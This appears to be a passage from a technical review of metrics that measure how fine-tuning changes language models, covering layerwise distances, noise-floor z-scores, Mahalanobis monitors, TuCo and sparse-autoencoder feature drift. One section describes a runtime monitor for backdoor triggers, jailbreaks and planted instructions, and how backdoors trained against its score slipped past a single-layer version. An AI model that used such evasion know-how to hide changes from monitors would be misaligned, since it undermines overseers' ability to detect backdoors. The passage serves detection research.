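In Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning test, the lowest-scoring of the initially safe models complied with the fewest harmful requests after training on 200 harmless examples. One model's position in such a small group is weak evidence for any formula, and depth may have influenced the ranking.

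The score uses a base model, but it measures how an aligned model separates two kinds of prompt, not how far its hidden states have moved. A researcher could apply the same depth weights to a profile of distances, but would need to justify them separately. Lee and colleagues note that an early peak in their measure may reflect the input's format rather than the representation used for refusing, but a researcher looking for side effects may want to detect an early change.

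### Comparing each layer with its noise floor

The rules so far treat a distance of 0.1 as equally remarkable at every layer. This is wrong if retraining with a new random seed usually changes the last layer by 0.3 and the first by only 0.02. To correct for it, a researcher can measure the noise floor at each layer, subtract its mean m and divide by its standard deviation s:

$$z_\ell = \frac{d_\ell - m_\ell}{s_\ell}, \qquad \bar z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} z_\ell.$$

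Suppose the noise floor for models A and B has means of (0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.30) and standard deviations of (0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.10). The z-scores are then (0, 0, 0, 1) for A, which average 0.25, and (8, 9, 4, −1.5) for B, which average 4.9. By this rule B has changed far more than A, although A scored higher under the maximum and depth weighting. The 0.40 at A's last layer is unremarkable because models that differ only in their seed are often about that far apart there. The 0.10 at B's first layer is five times the average for such models.

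B's last layer has a negative z-score, which cancels part of the evidence from the other layers when the scores are averaged. Setting negative values to zero would raise B's average to 5.25. The better choice depends on whether an unusually small distance in one layer should offset a large one in another layer, which it probably shouldn't for an alarm.

A z-score measures how unusual a change is, not how large it is or whether users would notice it. If the early layers hardly vary between training runs, even a tiny change there can have a z-score of 9.

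The results also depend on standard deviations, which take many measurements to estimate well. With five independent measurements from a normal distribution, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third. If the true standard deviations at the first two layers were 0.03 instead of 0.01, B's average z-score would fall from 4.9 to 2.0. Dividing each distance by the mean of the noise floor is cruder but needs only the means. This gives average ratios of 1.08 for A and 3.0 for B.

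### Allowing for correlated layers

An average of z-scores treats the layers as separate pieces of evidence, but neighbouring layers often change together. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$D_M = \sqrt{(d-m)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (d-m)}.$$

Here d is the whole profile, m is the mean profile of the noise floor, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each layer varies and which layers vary together. If the layers are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the square root of the sum of the squared z-scores.

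Suppose two neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.9 in the noise floor, and both have a z-score of 2. Their Mahalanobis distance is 2.05, barely more than the 2 for one layer alone, because the second layer adds almost no new information. If the layers were uncorrelated, the distance would be 2.83. If one layer has a z-score of 2 and the other −2, with the same correlation of 0.9, the distance is 8.9, because layers that normally change together have moved in opposite directions.

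If the layers were uncorrelated, models A and B would have Mahalanobis distances of 1.0 and 12.8. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of layers, the distances are 2.0 and 19.2. Ordinary noise in four layers gives a distance of about 2, so A is unremarkable in both cases. Mahalanobis distance doesn't distinguish between unusually high and unusually low values, so a model that has changed much less than the noise floor would also get a high score.

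Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use this approach to monitor a model while people are using it. Their system looks for inputs that trigger a backdoor (a harmful behaviour hidden in the model during training), jailbreaks, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. It needs no reference model. For each input, the method takes the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and goes through four steps:

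1. It calculates the change from each layer to the next, h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.
2. It standardises every coordinate of that change, using 200 clean examples, and takes the length of the result.
3. It converts the length at each layer into a z-score, again using the clean examples.
4. It combines the z-scores into a Mahalanobis distance and blocks the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The covariance matrix for a model with 32 layers has 528 different variances and covariances, and even 200 examples are too few to estimate them well. Min and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one that has equal variances and no correlations.

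The test compared the full method with a version that monitors only the third-from-last layer, using 14 backdoors in each of four models. "Missed" is the average share of triggered inputs that the monitor failed to block, and "false alarms" is the share of clean inputs that it blocked.

| Model | Missed, one layer | Missed, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
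| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Combining all layers helped greatly on Qwen2.5-7B, where many backdoors were easiest to detect in the middle layers. For one backdoor, the single-layer version missed 70% of the triggered inputs, while the full method missed none. On Gemma-2-9B, the late layers carried most of the signal, and the single-layer version did slightly better. The full method's small advantage on Qwen2.5-14B may come from a more sensitive threshold, since it also raised more false alarms there.

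The average results also don't show that including every layer sometimes diluted a strong local signal. For one backdoor in Llama-3-8B, the single-layer version missed 0.5% of triggered inputs, while the full method missed 30%. An auditor who knows which layer to measure can do better with that layer alone, but the best layer in this study ranged from 3 to 45, depending on the model and the backdoor.

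Using all layers also makes the measure harder to game. Min and colleagues trained backdoors into Llama-3-8B while penalizing high Mahalanobis scores. With a moderate penalty, the all-layer method missed between 0% and 15.5% of triggered inputs, depending on the backdoor, while the single-layer version missed between 35% and 98.5%. With a stronger penalty, the all-layer method missed 76.5% of triggered inputs for one backdoor. A developer who wanted a model to look unchanged could therefore probably defeat a last-layer measure more easily than an all-layer one, though neither is safe.

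To apply the method to fine-tuning, a researcher could replace the change between layers with the difference between two models. Replacing the 200 clean examples is harder. If each example is a separate training run, few researchers can produce 200 of them, and with fewer examples than layers the estimated covariance matrix can't be inverted without shrinkage. If each example is a text, there are plenty, but the covariance then describes how the difference varies between texts rather than between training runs. Such a measure could identify texts on which a fine-tuned model differs unusually from its reference, but it couldn't establish that the model as a whole has changed by more than the noise floor.

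The examples also have to resemble the inputs the researcher will apply the measure to. Min and colleagues found that general instructions didn't work as a baseline for emails or questions about code. Even with suitable examples, their threshold was too low. They aimed for false alarms on 10% of clean inputs, but the average in the backdoor tests was between 12.5% and 15.7%. They attribute this to the limited number of examples.

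### Adding different kinds of measurement

A composite score adds measurements of different kinds, such as a cosine distance between hidden states and a KL divergence between outputs. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, while KL has no upper limit and its value depends on the units. Suppose one fine-tuned model has a cosine distance of 0.50 and a KL of 0.30 nats, and another has 0.10 and 0.65. The sums are 0.80 and 0.75, so the first model appears to have changed more. In bits, the same KL values are 0.43 and 0.94, which makes the sums 0.93 and 1.04, so the second model appears to have changed more.

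Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a composite score called the Goal Drift Index. They wanted to detect whether Qwen3-8B drifts away from its original goals when it repeatedly revises its own answers. The index compares later answers with the first one, so it involves neither a depth profile nor a separate fine-tuned model:

$$\mathrm{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}.$$

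The semantic part is half the cosine distance between embeddings of the two answers. The lexical part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their word frequencies, and the structural part compares features such as length and lists. All three lie between 0 and 1. The distributional part is a Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that one set of embeddings must move to match another. Sahoo and colleagues give no upper limit for it. A Wasserstein distance of 1.6 would contribute 0.46, enough to exceed their alarm threshold of 0.44 on its own, while a complete change of vocabulary would contribute at most 0.12.

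Sahoo and colleagues conclude from semantic drift's weight of 0.38 that it contributes most to the index, but a component's contribution also depends on its typical size. For example, two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a semantic drift of 0.05, which adds only 0.019 to the index, while a structural difference of 0.5 adds 0.105.

One paper fitted the weights to examples that people had labelled as drift or no drift. This is better than guessing, but such weights need testing on new data. The result is hard to assess because the paper reports inconsistent figures. It gives the size of the calibration set as 6 tasks in one place and 18 in another, and the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, each time with the same count of 173 out of 189.

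Putting several components on a common scale is useful for comparing hidden states and outputs. Dividing each component by its own variation in the noise floor would also cancel the units, so the choice between nats and bits would no longer matter. Someone still has to decide how much an unusual KL should count relative to an unusual cosine distance. If no behavioural evidence settles this, reporting the two values separately is safer than adding them.

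### How much a summary can lose

A study of a different task gives some idea of what is lost by summarising measurements from a sequence of layers. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, tried to detect when a model mentions an object that isn't in the image. At each layer, they measured how the model distributes its attention over the image, then calculated the KL divergence between that distribution and the one at the previous layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 31 values. A small neural network then used this sequence to predict whether each object was in the image.

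Accuracy was measured with AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hallucinated object than to a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 88.0% with the full sequence and 80.6% with only its mean, maximum and standard deviation. The mean alone gave 78.2% and the maximum alone 72.7%. Keeping five values around the peak gave 79.1%, so the useful information wasn't all near the largest change.

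These numbers may understate how much the summaries lost. The complete detector also uses the probability of the object's name before and after part of the image is masked. The complete detector's AUROC matches the result for the full sequence, so Wen and colleagues probably kept these probabilities in every version. In a separate test, the probabilities alone reached 72.8%, so if every version included them, the maximum added essentially nothing.

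The loss could be smaller or larger for fine-tuning, because this experiment compared layers within one model and tested the summaries on only one model and one dataset. The detector also learned which layers to use from labelled examples. An auditor who has two models but no labelled changes in behaviour can't learn this, so the full profile may not improve their first judgement at all. It is still worth publishing alongside the aggregated number, because doing so takes almost no extra effort and lets other researchers apply a different rule once they have evidence about behaviour.

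## Can fine-tuning's contribution be added up through a forward pass?

The difference that each layer adds to the gap between two models mixes the effect of the layer's own changed weights with its response to a changed input. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, separate them by giving both versions of each layer the same input. Their measure, Tuning Contribution (TuCo), applies to a single forward pass, which is one run of the model over a prompt. The calculation has four steps:

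1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and store the hidden states that enter each layer.
2. Give these hidden states to the reference model's version of the layer. Its output is the pretraining component, P.
3. Subtract P from the output of the fine-tuned layer. The difference is the fine-tuning component, F.
4. Add up each component over all layers at the last token, and compare the sizes of the two sums.

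If h is the fine-tuned model's hidden state and f is the vector that a layer adds, then

$$P_\ell = f^{\mathrm{ref}}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad F_\ell = f^{\mathrm{ft}}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) - P_\ell, \qquad \mathrm{TuCo} = \frac{\big\|\sum_\ell F_\ell\big\|_1}{\big\|\sum_\ell P_\ell\big\|_1 + \big\|\sum_\ell F_\ell\big\|_1}.$$

The norm here is the L1 norm, the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. A few very large coordinates influence it less than they influence the Euclidean length. In a vector with one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of 1, the large one accounts for 20% of the L1 norm but 99.6% of the squared Euclidean length.

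TuCo lies between 0 and 1 and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Nuti and colleagues use only the last token because the model predicts the next token from it.

### Changed weights and changed inputs

Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 1. In the reference model, layer 1 adds 1 and layer 2 adds half of its input, so the hidden state becomes 2 and then 3. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds 2. The hidden state becomes 3 and then 4.5.

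The gap between the models grows from 1 to 1.5 in layer 2, so plain subtraction attributes a change of 0.5 to that layer, even though fine-tuning didn't change its weights. TuCo attributes no change to it, because both versions of layer 2 add 1.5 when their input is 3. The fine-tuning components add up to 1 and the pretraining components to 2.5, so TuCo is 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 0.29.

In general, the difference that appears at a layer is

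$$f^{\mathrm{ft}}_\ell(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell-1}) - f^{\mathrm{ref}}_\ell(h^{\mathrm{ref}}_{\ell-1}) = F_\ell + \big[f^{\mathrm{ref}}_\ell(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell-1}) - f^{\mathrm{ref}}_\ell(h^{\mathrm{ref}}_{\ell-1})\big].$$

The bracket is the reference layer's response to a changed input, and TuCo counts it as pretraining. This matters if fine-tuning works mainly by activating abilities the model already had. For example, a pretrained model might have late layers that can produce a refusal, and fine-tuning might only teach an early layer to add a small vector that triggers them. The reference model would not have refused, so the refusal is due to fine-tuning, but TuCo counts only the small vector as fine-tuning's contribution.

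Nuti and colleagues justify the split with an idealised case in which fine-tuning keeps all of a model's circuits (parts of the network that carry out particular tasks) and adds new ones. F is then the combined output of the new circuits. The two parts still add up for any other fine-tuned model, but F is harder to interpret if fine-tuning weakened or removed something. For example, if a one-layer model adds a vector v before fine-tuning, TuCo is 0.5 both when fine-tuning makes the layer add 2v (so F is v) and when it makes the layer add nothing (so F is −v).

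For the same reason, TuCo is not literally the fraction of the final hidden state that came from fine-tuning, although Nuti and colleagues suggest reading it that way.

### When contributions cancel

TuCo adds up vectors before measuring their size, so opposite contributions cancel. Suppose the fine-tuning components in a two-layer model are (1, 0) and (−1, 0.2). They add up to (0, 0.2), which has a norm of 0.2. If the pretraining components add up to a vector with a norm of 5, TuCo is 0.2/5.2, or about 0.04. Taking the norm of each fine-tuning component first would give 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, and the ratio would be 2.2/7.2, or about 0.31. (An average of per-layer distances can't cancel in this way, because distances are never negative.)

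The lower value is appropriate if the question is how much the changed weights directly added to the final hidden state. It can be misleading if one layer added a vector, the layers in between responded to it, and a later layer removed it. Suppose a hidden state starts at 1 and passes through three layers. In the reference model, layers 1 and 3 add nothing. After fine-tuning, layer 1 adds 1 and layer 3 subtracts 1. Layer 2 adds half its input in both models. The reference model's hidden state is 1, 1.5 and 1.5 after the three layers, and the fine-tuned model's is 2, 3 and 2. The fine-tuning components cancel, so TuCo is 0, but the final hidden states differ by 0.5.

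A simpler measure would detect this difference. Nuti and colleagues define OutputCo, which runs the two models separately and compares only their final hidden states:

$$\mathrm{OutputCo} = \frac{\|h^{\mathrm{ft}}_L - h^{\mathrm{ref}}_L\|_1}{\|h^{\mathrm{ref}}_L\|_1 + \|h^{\mathrm{ft}}_L - h^{\mathrm{ref}}_L\|_1}.$$

In the three-layer example, OutputCo is 0.5/2, or 0.25.

OutputCo can also be 0 when TuCo isn't. Suppose two models start from a hidden state of 0. In the reference model, layer 1 adds a vector h and layer 2 adds a copy of its input, giving 2h. After fine-tuning, layer 1 adds 2h and layer 2 adds nothing, which also gives 2h. The final hidden states are identical, so OutputCo is 0. But the reference version of layer 2 would have added another 2h to the fine-tuned model's hidden state. The fine-tuning components are therefore h and −2h, and the pretraining components are h and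 2h. The sums are −h and 3h, so TuCo is 0.25. (This example comes from Nuti and colleagues, but the layer functions printed in their paper don't produce the values in their table. The layers described here do.)

The two measures also behaved differently in a real model. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B everyday questions, each answered "No", followed by a question about the weather. As they added more examples, OutputCo initially fell while TuCo rose. They interpret the rise as growing activity in refusal circuits created by fine-tuning, even though the output had stopped changing. This is plausible, but they tested one model on one kind of prompt and did not identify the circuits. OutputCo may have fallen because the pretrained model also continued the pattern and answered "No".

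### A bound that is too loose to use

Nuti and colleagues derived TuCo from a bound on the gap between the final hidden states. They calculate the same ratio after every layer, over all tokens instead of only the last, and call the largest value β. They then prove that

$$\|h^{\mathrm{ft}}_L - h^{\mathrm{ref}}_L\|_1 \;\le\; L\,M\,(1+B)^L\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

L is the number of layers, and M is the largest norm that a reference layer's output can have. B is a Lipschitz constant, which means that the distance between a reference layer's outputs for two inputs is at most B times the distance between the inputs.

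The factor (1 + B)^L bounds how much a gap can grow across L layers. The residual stream carries any existing gap forward, and the next layer's response can add at most B times that gap, so each layer multiplies it by at most 1 + B. The rest of the formula bounds the accumulated fine-tuning component. The pretraining components add up to at most LM, and the fine-tuning components add up to at most β/(1 − β) times that.

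The bound is a good reason to look at the ratio, because a β of 0 guarantees identical final hidden states and the largest gap the bound allows shrinks as β approaches 0. But the bound grows quickly with depth. For 32 layers, (1 + B)^L is about 21 if B is 0.1 and 4.3 billion if B is 1.

A cruder argument often gives a tighter limit. Each reference layer adds at most M, so the two final hidden states differ by at most LM(2 − β)/(1 − β), whatever B is. If β is 0.04, the proved bound is tighter than this limit only when (1 + B)^L is below 49, which in a 32-layer model requires B to be below about 0.13.

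It is very unlikely that anyone could guarantee such a small B for an ordinary transformer. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Nuti and colleagues avoid this problem by pointing out that transformers normalise the inputs to each layer. The normalisation divides a vector by roughly its length, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the constant they cite, this step can magnify differences between vectors close to zero about 316-fold. If B were 316, (1 + B)^L would be about 10⁸⁰ for 32 layers. Hidden states are rarely that close to zero, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

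Measuring B only around realistic inputs would help, but the result would then depend on the prompt. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) found that this local constant grows roughly with the fourth root of a text's length, so it doubles when the text is 16 times longer. In the worst case, it grows with the square root of the length.

Training a model to have a small Lipschitz constant can reduce its accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 10 for the whole network reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

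Even a useful bound on β wouldn't apply directly to TuCo, which uses only the last token and the totals after the final layer. Nuti and colleagues made this change so that the shares of pretraining and fine-tuning would add up to 1. In their four-layer example, fine-tuning adds h and then −h/2 in the first two layers, and the pretraining components add the same two vectors in the next two. Both totals are h/2, so TuCo is 0.5. But β is 1, because at the end of the first layer only fine-tuning has contributed anything. The disadvantage of using totals is that a low TuCo doesn't guarantee a small final gap, as the three-layer example with a TuCo of 0 shows.

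### Making the component larger or smaller

Nuti and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning component affects behaviour by multiplying it by a factor α at every layer:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + P_\ell + \alpha F_\ell.$$

An α of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and an α of 0 returns every layer to its reference version. The experiments covered seven values from 0.75 to 1.25 on nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One test used 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality, politics, morality, religion and desires. The other was MMLU, which has 57 subjects. In each case, α was chosen on four-fifths of the questions and its effect was measured on the rest.

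Choosing α to increase agreement with the 23 traits and views raised agreement by an average of 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing α to reduce agreement lowered it by 2.3 to 13.3 points. These figures are from the appendix, but the main text gives 2.8 to 25.2 points for the reductions. The effect varied widely between models. Agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 30.5 points in Llama 2 7B, but by only 0.5 in a version of Zephyr. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B gained 4.7 points in the humanities, while Gemma 7B hardly changed in any group of subjects.

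Changing α was bound to have some effect, because lowering it far enough restores the reference model's layers. The more informative results are that moderate changes around 1 already shifted behaviour, and that agreement with Christian beliefs rose gradually with α in most models. However, the experiment is only indirect evidence for TuCo, because it scales the component by the same factor on every prompt, whereas TuCo compares the component's size on different prompts. The best α can also be below 1, so a gain from adjusting α doesn't necessarily mean the model needed more of what it learned in fine-tuning.

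### Which prompts have a low TuCo?

A measure of fine-tuning's contribution should be higher on chat prompts than on ordinary web text, which resembles pretraining data. Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo on conversations from a fine-tuning dataset and on 1,000 short web excerpts. They also tested adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

The table gives their results as AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They expected TuCo to be higher for chat than for web text, lower for harmful requests with adversarial text than without it, and lower where safety training failed than elsewhere.

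| Model | Chat or web text | Adversarial text or none | Safety training failed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | – | 0.51 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.93 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral 0.1 7B | 0.98 | – | – |
| Mistral 0.2 7B | 0.89 | – | – |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 0.63 | 0.65 | – |

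TuCo separated chat from web text almost perfectly in most models, but only slightly better than chance in Zephyr Gemma. Chat and web text differ in both format and content, so a high AUC doesn't establish which difference TuCo responds to.

The results for translated requests were less consistent. Nuti and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare on the web, where safety training tends to be weaker. TuCo was usually lower for these translations than for the English originals, with AUCs from 0.76 to 1.0 in seven models. But when they compared the rare languages with Japanese, the AUC was 0.12 in Gemma 7B and 0.23 in Zephyr Gemma, so TuCo was usually higher in the rare languages. All of these requests were harmful, so the test can't distinguish a failure of safety training from a general effect of language. Translating harmless requests too would help separate the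 two.

Another test varied the number of examples of harmful answers in the prompt. In both Llama 2 models and Gemma 7B, TuCo fell as the number increased. In Llama 3 8B, it fell only up to 13 examples, by which point the model already gave many harmful answers. Prompt length alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because TuCo initially rose in Llama 2 7B when the examples were everyday questions answered "No".

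The last column of the table concerns whether the model failed to refuse. Nuti and colleagues generated eight short answers to each prompt and counted safety training as having failed on a harmful prompt if at least two were not refusals. They identified refusals by searching for a list of phrases that includes "However,", so some labels are probably wrong. Llama 3 8B's AUC of 0.51 is also very uncertain, because its safety training failed on only 0.24% of the prompts.

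Nuti and colleagues argue from these results that TuCo measures fine-tuning's effect on the answer and not just superficial properties of the prompt. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the prompts on which safety training didn't fail include harmless ones and harmful ones with no adversarial text. In Llama 2 7B, safety training failed on 0.19% of prompts without adversarial text, so nearly all the failures involved such text. TuCo could therefore reach a high AUC just by responding to adversarial text, whether or not the attack worked. Comparing successful and unsuccessful adversarial prompts would be a better test. Nuti and colleagues stress that they intend TuCo for analysis and not for detecting attacks.

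### A later use in image classification

In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) applied TuCo to models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned the models to recognise 20 classes, such as kinds of food or aircraft, with many training images for ten classes and very few for the other ten. Fine-tuning often made the models worse at recognising the rare classes. Describing the classes differently in the prompt recovered some of this loss. On the food images, the models identified 71.7% of rare-class examples with a different description, compared with 65.7% using the one from training.

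Ben Baruch and colleagues suspected that the different description made the models rely less on what they had learned in fine-tuning. TuCo was lower with a different description in all 16 fine-tuned models they examined, and on 86% of the test images. When they kept the original description and gradually reduced the fine-tuning component to zero, the share of rare-class images identified correctly rose from 67.9% to 89.2% for food and from 34.3% to 77.7% for aircraft. Changing the description then no longer gave an advantage.

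Much of that improvement is unsurprising because removing the component restores the pretrained model's language layers, which had never learned to favour the common classes. The consistent fall in TuCo is better evidence that the measure responds to something useful. But TuCo fell by a similar amount for the common classes, which the models often recognised slightly less well with a different description. A low TuCo therefore doesn't show whether an answer has improved or worsened. It accompanied the recovery of knowledge suppressed by fine-tuning in this study, and often accompanied a failure to refuse in the tests with adversarial prompts.

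## Should only some features or directions count?

Like TuCo, a distance over the whole hidden state depends on the size of a change and not on its direction. If δ is the difference between the two models' hidden states, and v₁ to v_D are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

$$\|\delta\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} (\delta\cdot v_i)^2.$$

Relative L2 distance counts movement equally in every direction, regardless of its effect on later layers. Suppose a hidden state has length 100, and the prompts a model refuses differ from those it answers by 3 units along one direction. A 2-unit move along that direction covers two-thirds of the gap and may well change whether the model refuses, but the relative L2 distance is only 0.02. A 20-unit move along a direction that later layers ignore gives a distance of 0.2. Kassem and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning often produces the first kind of change,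 which is small and confined to a few directions but has a large effect on behaviour.

### Measuring movement along one direction

A researcher who knows which direction v matters can project the change onto it:

$$s = v\cdot(h^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \|v\| = 1.$$

In the example, s is 2 if the hidden state moved towards refusal and −2 if it moved away, although the L2 distance is the same in both cases. Dividing s by the gap of 3 gives 0.67 or −0.67, which is the movement as a fraction of the gap. Opposite movements cancel in the mean of s, as they do in the mean shift, so it helps to report the spread of s as well.

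The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, get a refusal direction by subtracting a chat model's average hidden state on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. (Some researchers use similar directions for character traits to predict misalignment.)

If the chosen direction is wrong, the projection can miss the change. When its cosine similarity with the right direction is 0.5, a move of 2 units along the right direction gives a projection of 1. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so the same move gives a projection of 0.03. The projection can also register a change that doesn't matter. If v has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction that later layers do not use, the irrelevant move of 20 units gives a projection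 of 2, the same as a real shift towards refusal would give. Even a perfect refusal direction does not measure changes in other behaviour, such as medical advice.

### Thousands of directions at once

A sparse autoencoder avoids having to choose one direction in advance. It gives every feature in its dictionary a score and keeps the few that are high enough:

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

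*Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it is above that feature's own threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction ĥ adds up the active ones. Training the SAE brings ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the SAE features of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning. The reference model was the instruction-tuned version, and the SAEs came from a public collection trained on that version. Chopra fine-tuned a fresh copy on each of four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for tool calling. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models on held-out examples from the same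 task, first for the hidden states and then for the feature vectors z. These values are for the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 features.

| Task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
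| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The similarity of the hidden states never fell below 0.96, but the similarity of the features fell as low as 0.557. (Chopra's introduction gives 0.509 for the same task and layer, without naming the dictionary.) Chopra concludes that meaning changed greatly even though the hidden states appeared stable.

### Hidden change or exaggeration?

A cosine of 0.96 indicates less stability than it seems to. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by 28% of their length. Some of the similarity may also come from a component that is the same for every text. If a constant vector made up 90% of the squared length of both hidden states, removing it would lower the cosine from 0.96 to 0.6. An SAE subtracts an offset b before it scores the features, so this subtraction alone could produce much of the gap in the table. Chopra doesn't report the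 cosine after subtracting the reference model's mean hidden state, which would test this.

The thresholds can widen the gap further. Suppose four features have scores of (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) before fine-tuning and (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1) after it. The cosine between these lists is 0.98. With a threshold of 1, the feature vectors become (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.1, 1.1), and their cosine is 0.

Features change this easily in practice, even when the weights stay the same. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, gave models short sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". Adding adjectives typically turned off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*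 (2025) similarly found that replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap of active features by about 30%.

Bolik and colleagues also found that, of the lost features that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% scored near zero on the noun and few scored strongly negative. This fits the idea that features drop out easily, but "near zero" includes every score between the threshold and its negative, so many of these features' scores may have fallen a long way. Bolik and colleagues think accidental overlap between feature directions is unlikely to explain the losses by itself. Their count gives faint and strong features equal weight, while Chopra's cosine gives strong ones more, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

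Chopra's table gives some evidence that the features add information. At layer 22, the hidden states changed slightly less for refusals than for tool calling (0.980 compared with 0.976, where higher means less change), but the features changed much more (0.707 compared with 0.873). A measure that only magnified the change in the hidden states would have kept the two tasks in the same order. However, each task used its own test texts, and the order may have reversed because some texts have more features near their thresholds.

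Another problem is that a frozen dictionary may not fit the fine-tuned model. Chopra argues that because the SAEs were frozen, any change in the features reflects a real change in the model, but freezing only ensures that the same features are used to measure both models. If fine-tuning adds a direction for which the dictionary has no feature, the SAE may spread it over several old features that partly resemble it. A higher reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model would be a warning sign, but Chopra doesn't report this error.

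Both readings are probably partly right. The hidden states did change, and the features may help identify how, but a similarity of 0.557 doesn't mean nearly half of the model's concepts changed. A control could shift the original hidden states by a vector of the same length as the fine-tuning difference and measure how far the feature similarity falls. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned with a different random seed, would give a noise floor. Without either, it's hard to know whether 0.557 is surprising.

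Chopra reports that training the model to refuse changed 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22, and infers that safety training acts unusually early. But the procedure selects ten features for each direction of change it flags as unusual. It flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the feature counts are ten times the number of flagged directions. Measured by cosine similarity, refusal training changed layer 22 far more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

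### Does fine-tuning reuse old features?

Galichin and colleagues measured how well SAEs trained on a base model reconstruct the activations of its chat version. They trained SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from ordinary text to conversations worsened the reconstruction by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model worsened it by another 2–3%. This agrees with Kissane and colleagues' finding that SAEs usually transfer.

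Kissane and colleagues' explanation was that the two versions have similar hidden states. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at the tokens where the cosine similarity between the hidden states was below 0.9, which made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the base SAE's error on the chat model's hidden states was still only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' hidden states. But the active features differed. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each hidden state had 100 active features, the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them.

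Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate, instead of creating new ones. The evidence is suggestive, but a dictionary trained on the base model can only describe changes in terms of old features. Any new features would end up in the reconstruction error, which at 0.3 to 0.7 is large enough to contain them. The low overlap is also less striking because adding an adjective can easily change which features are active. These SAEs always keep exactly 100 features, so each one that becomes active must replace another.

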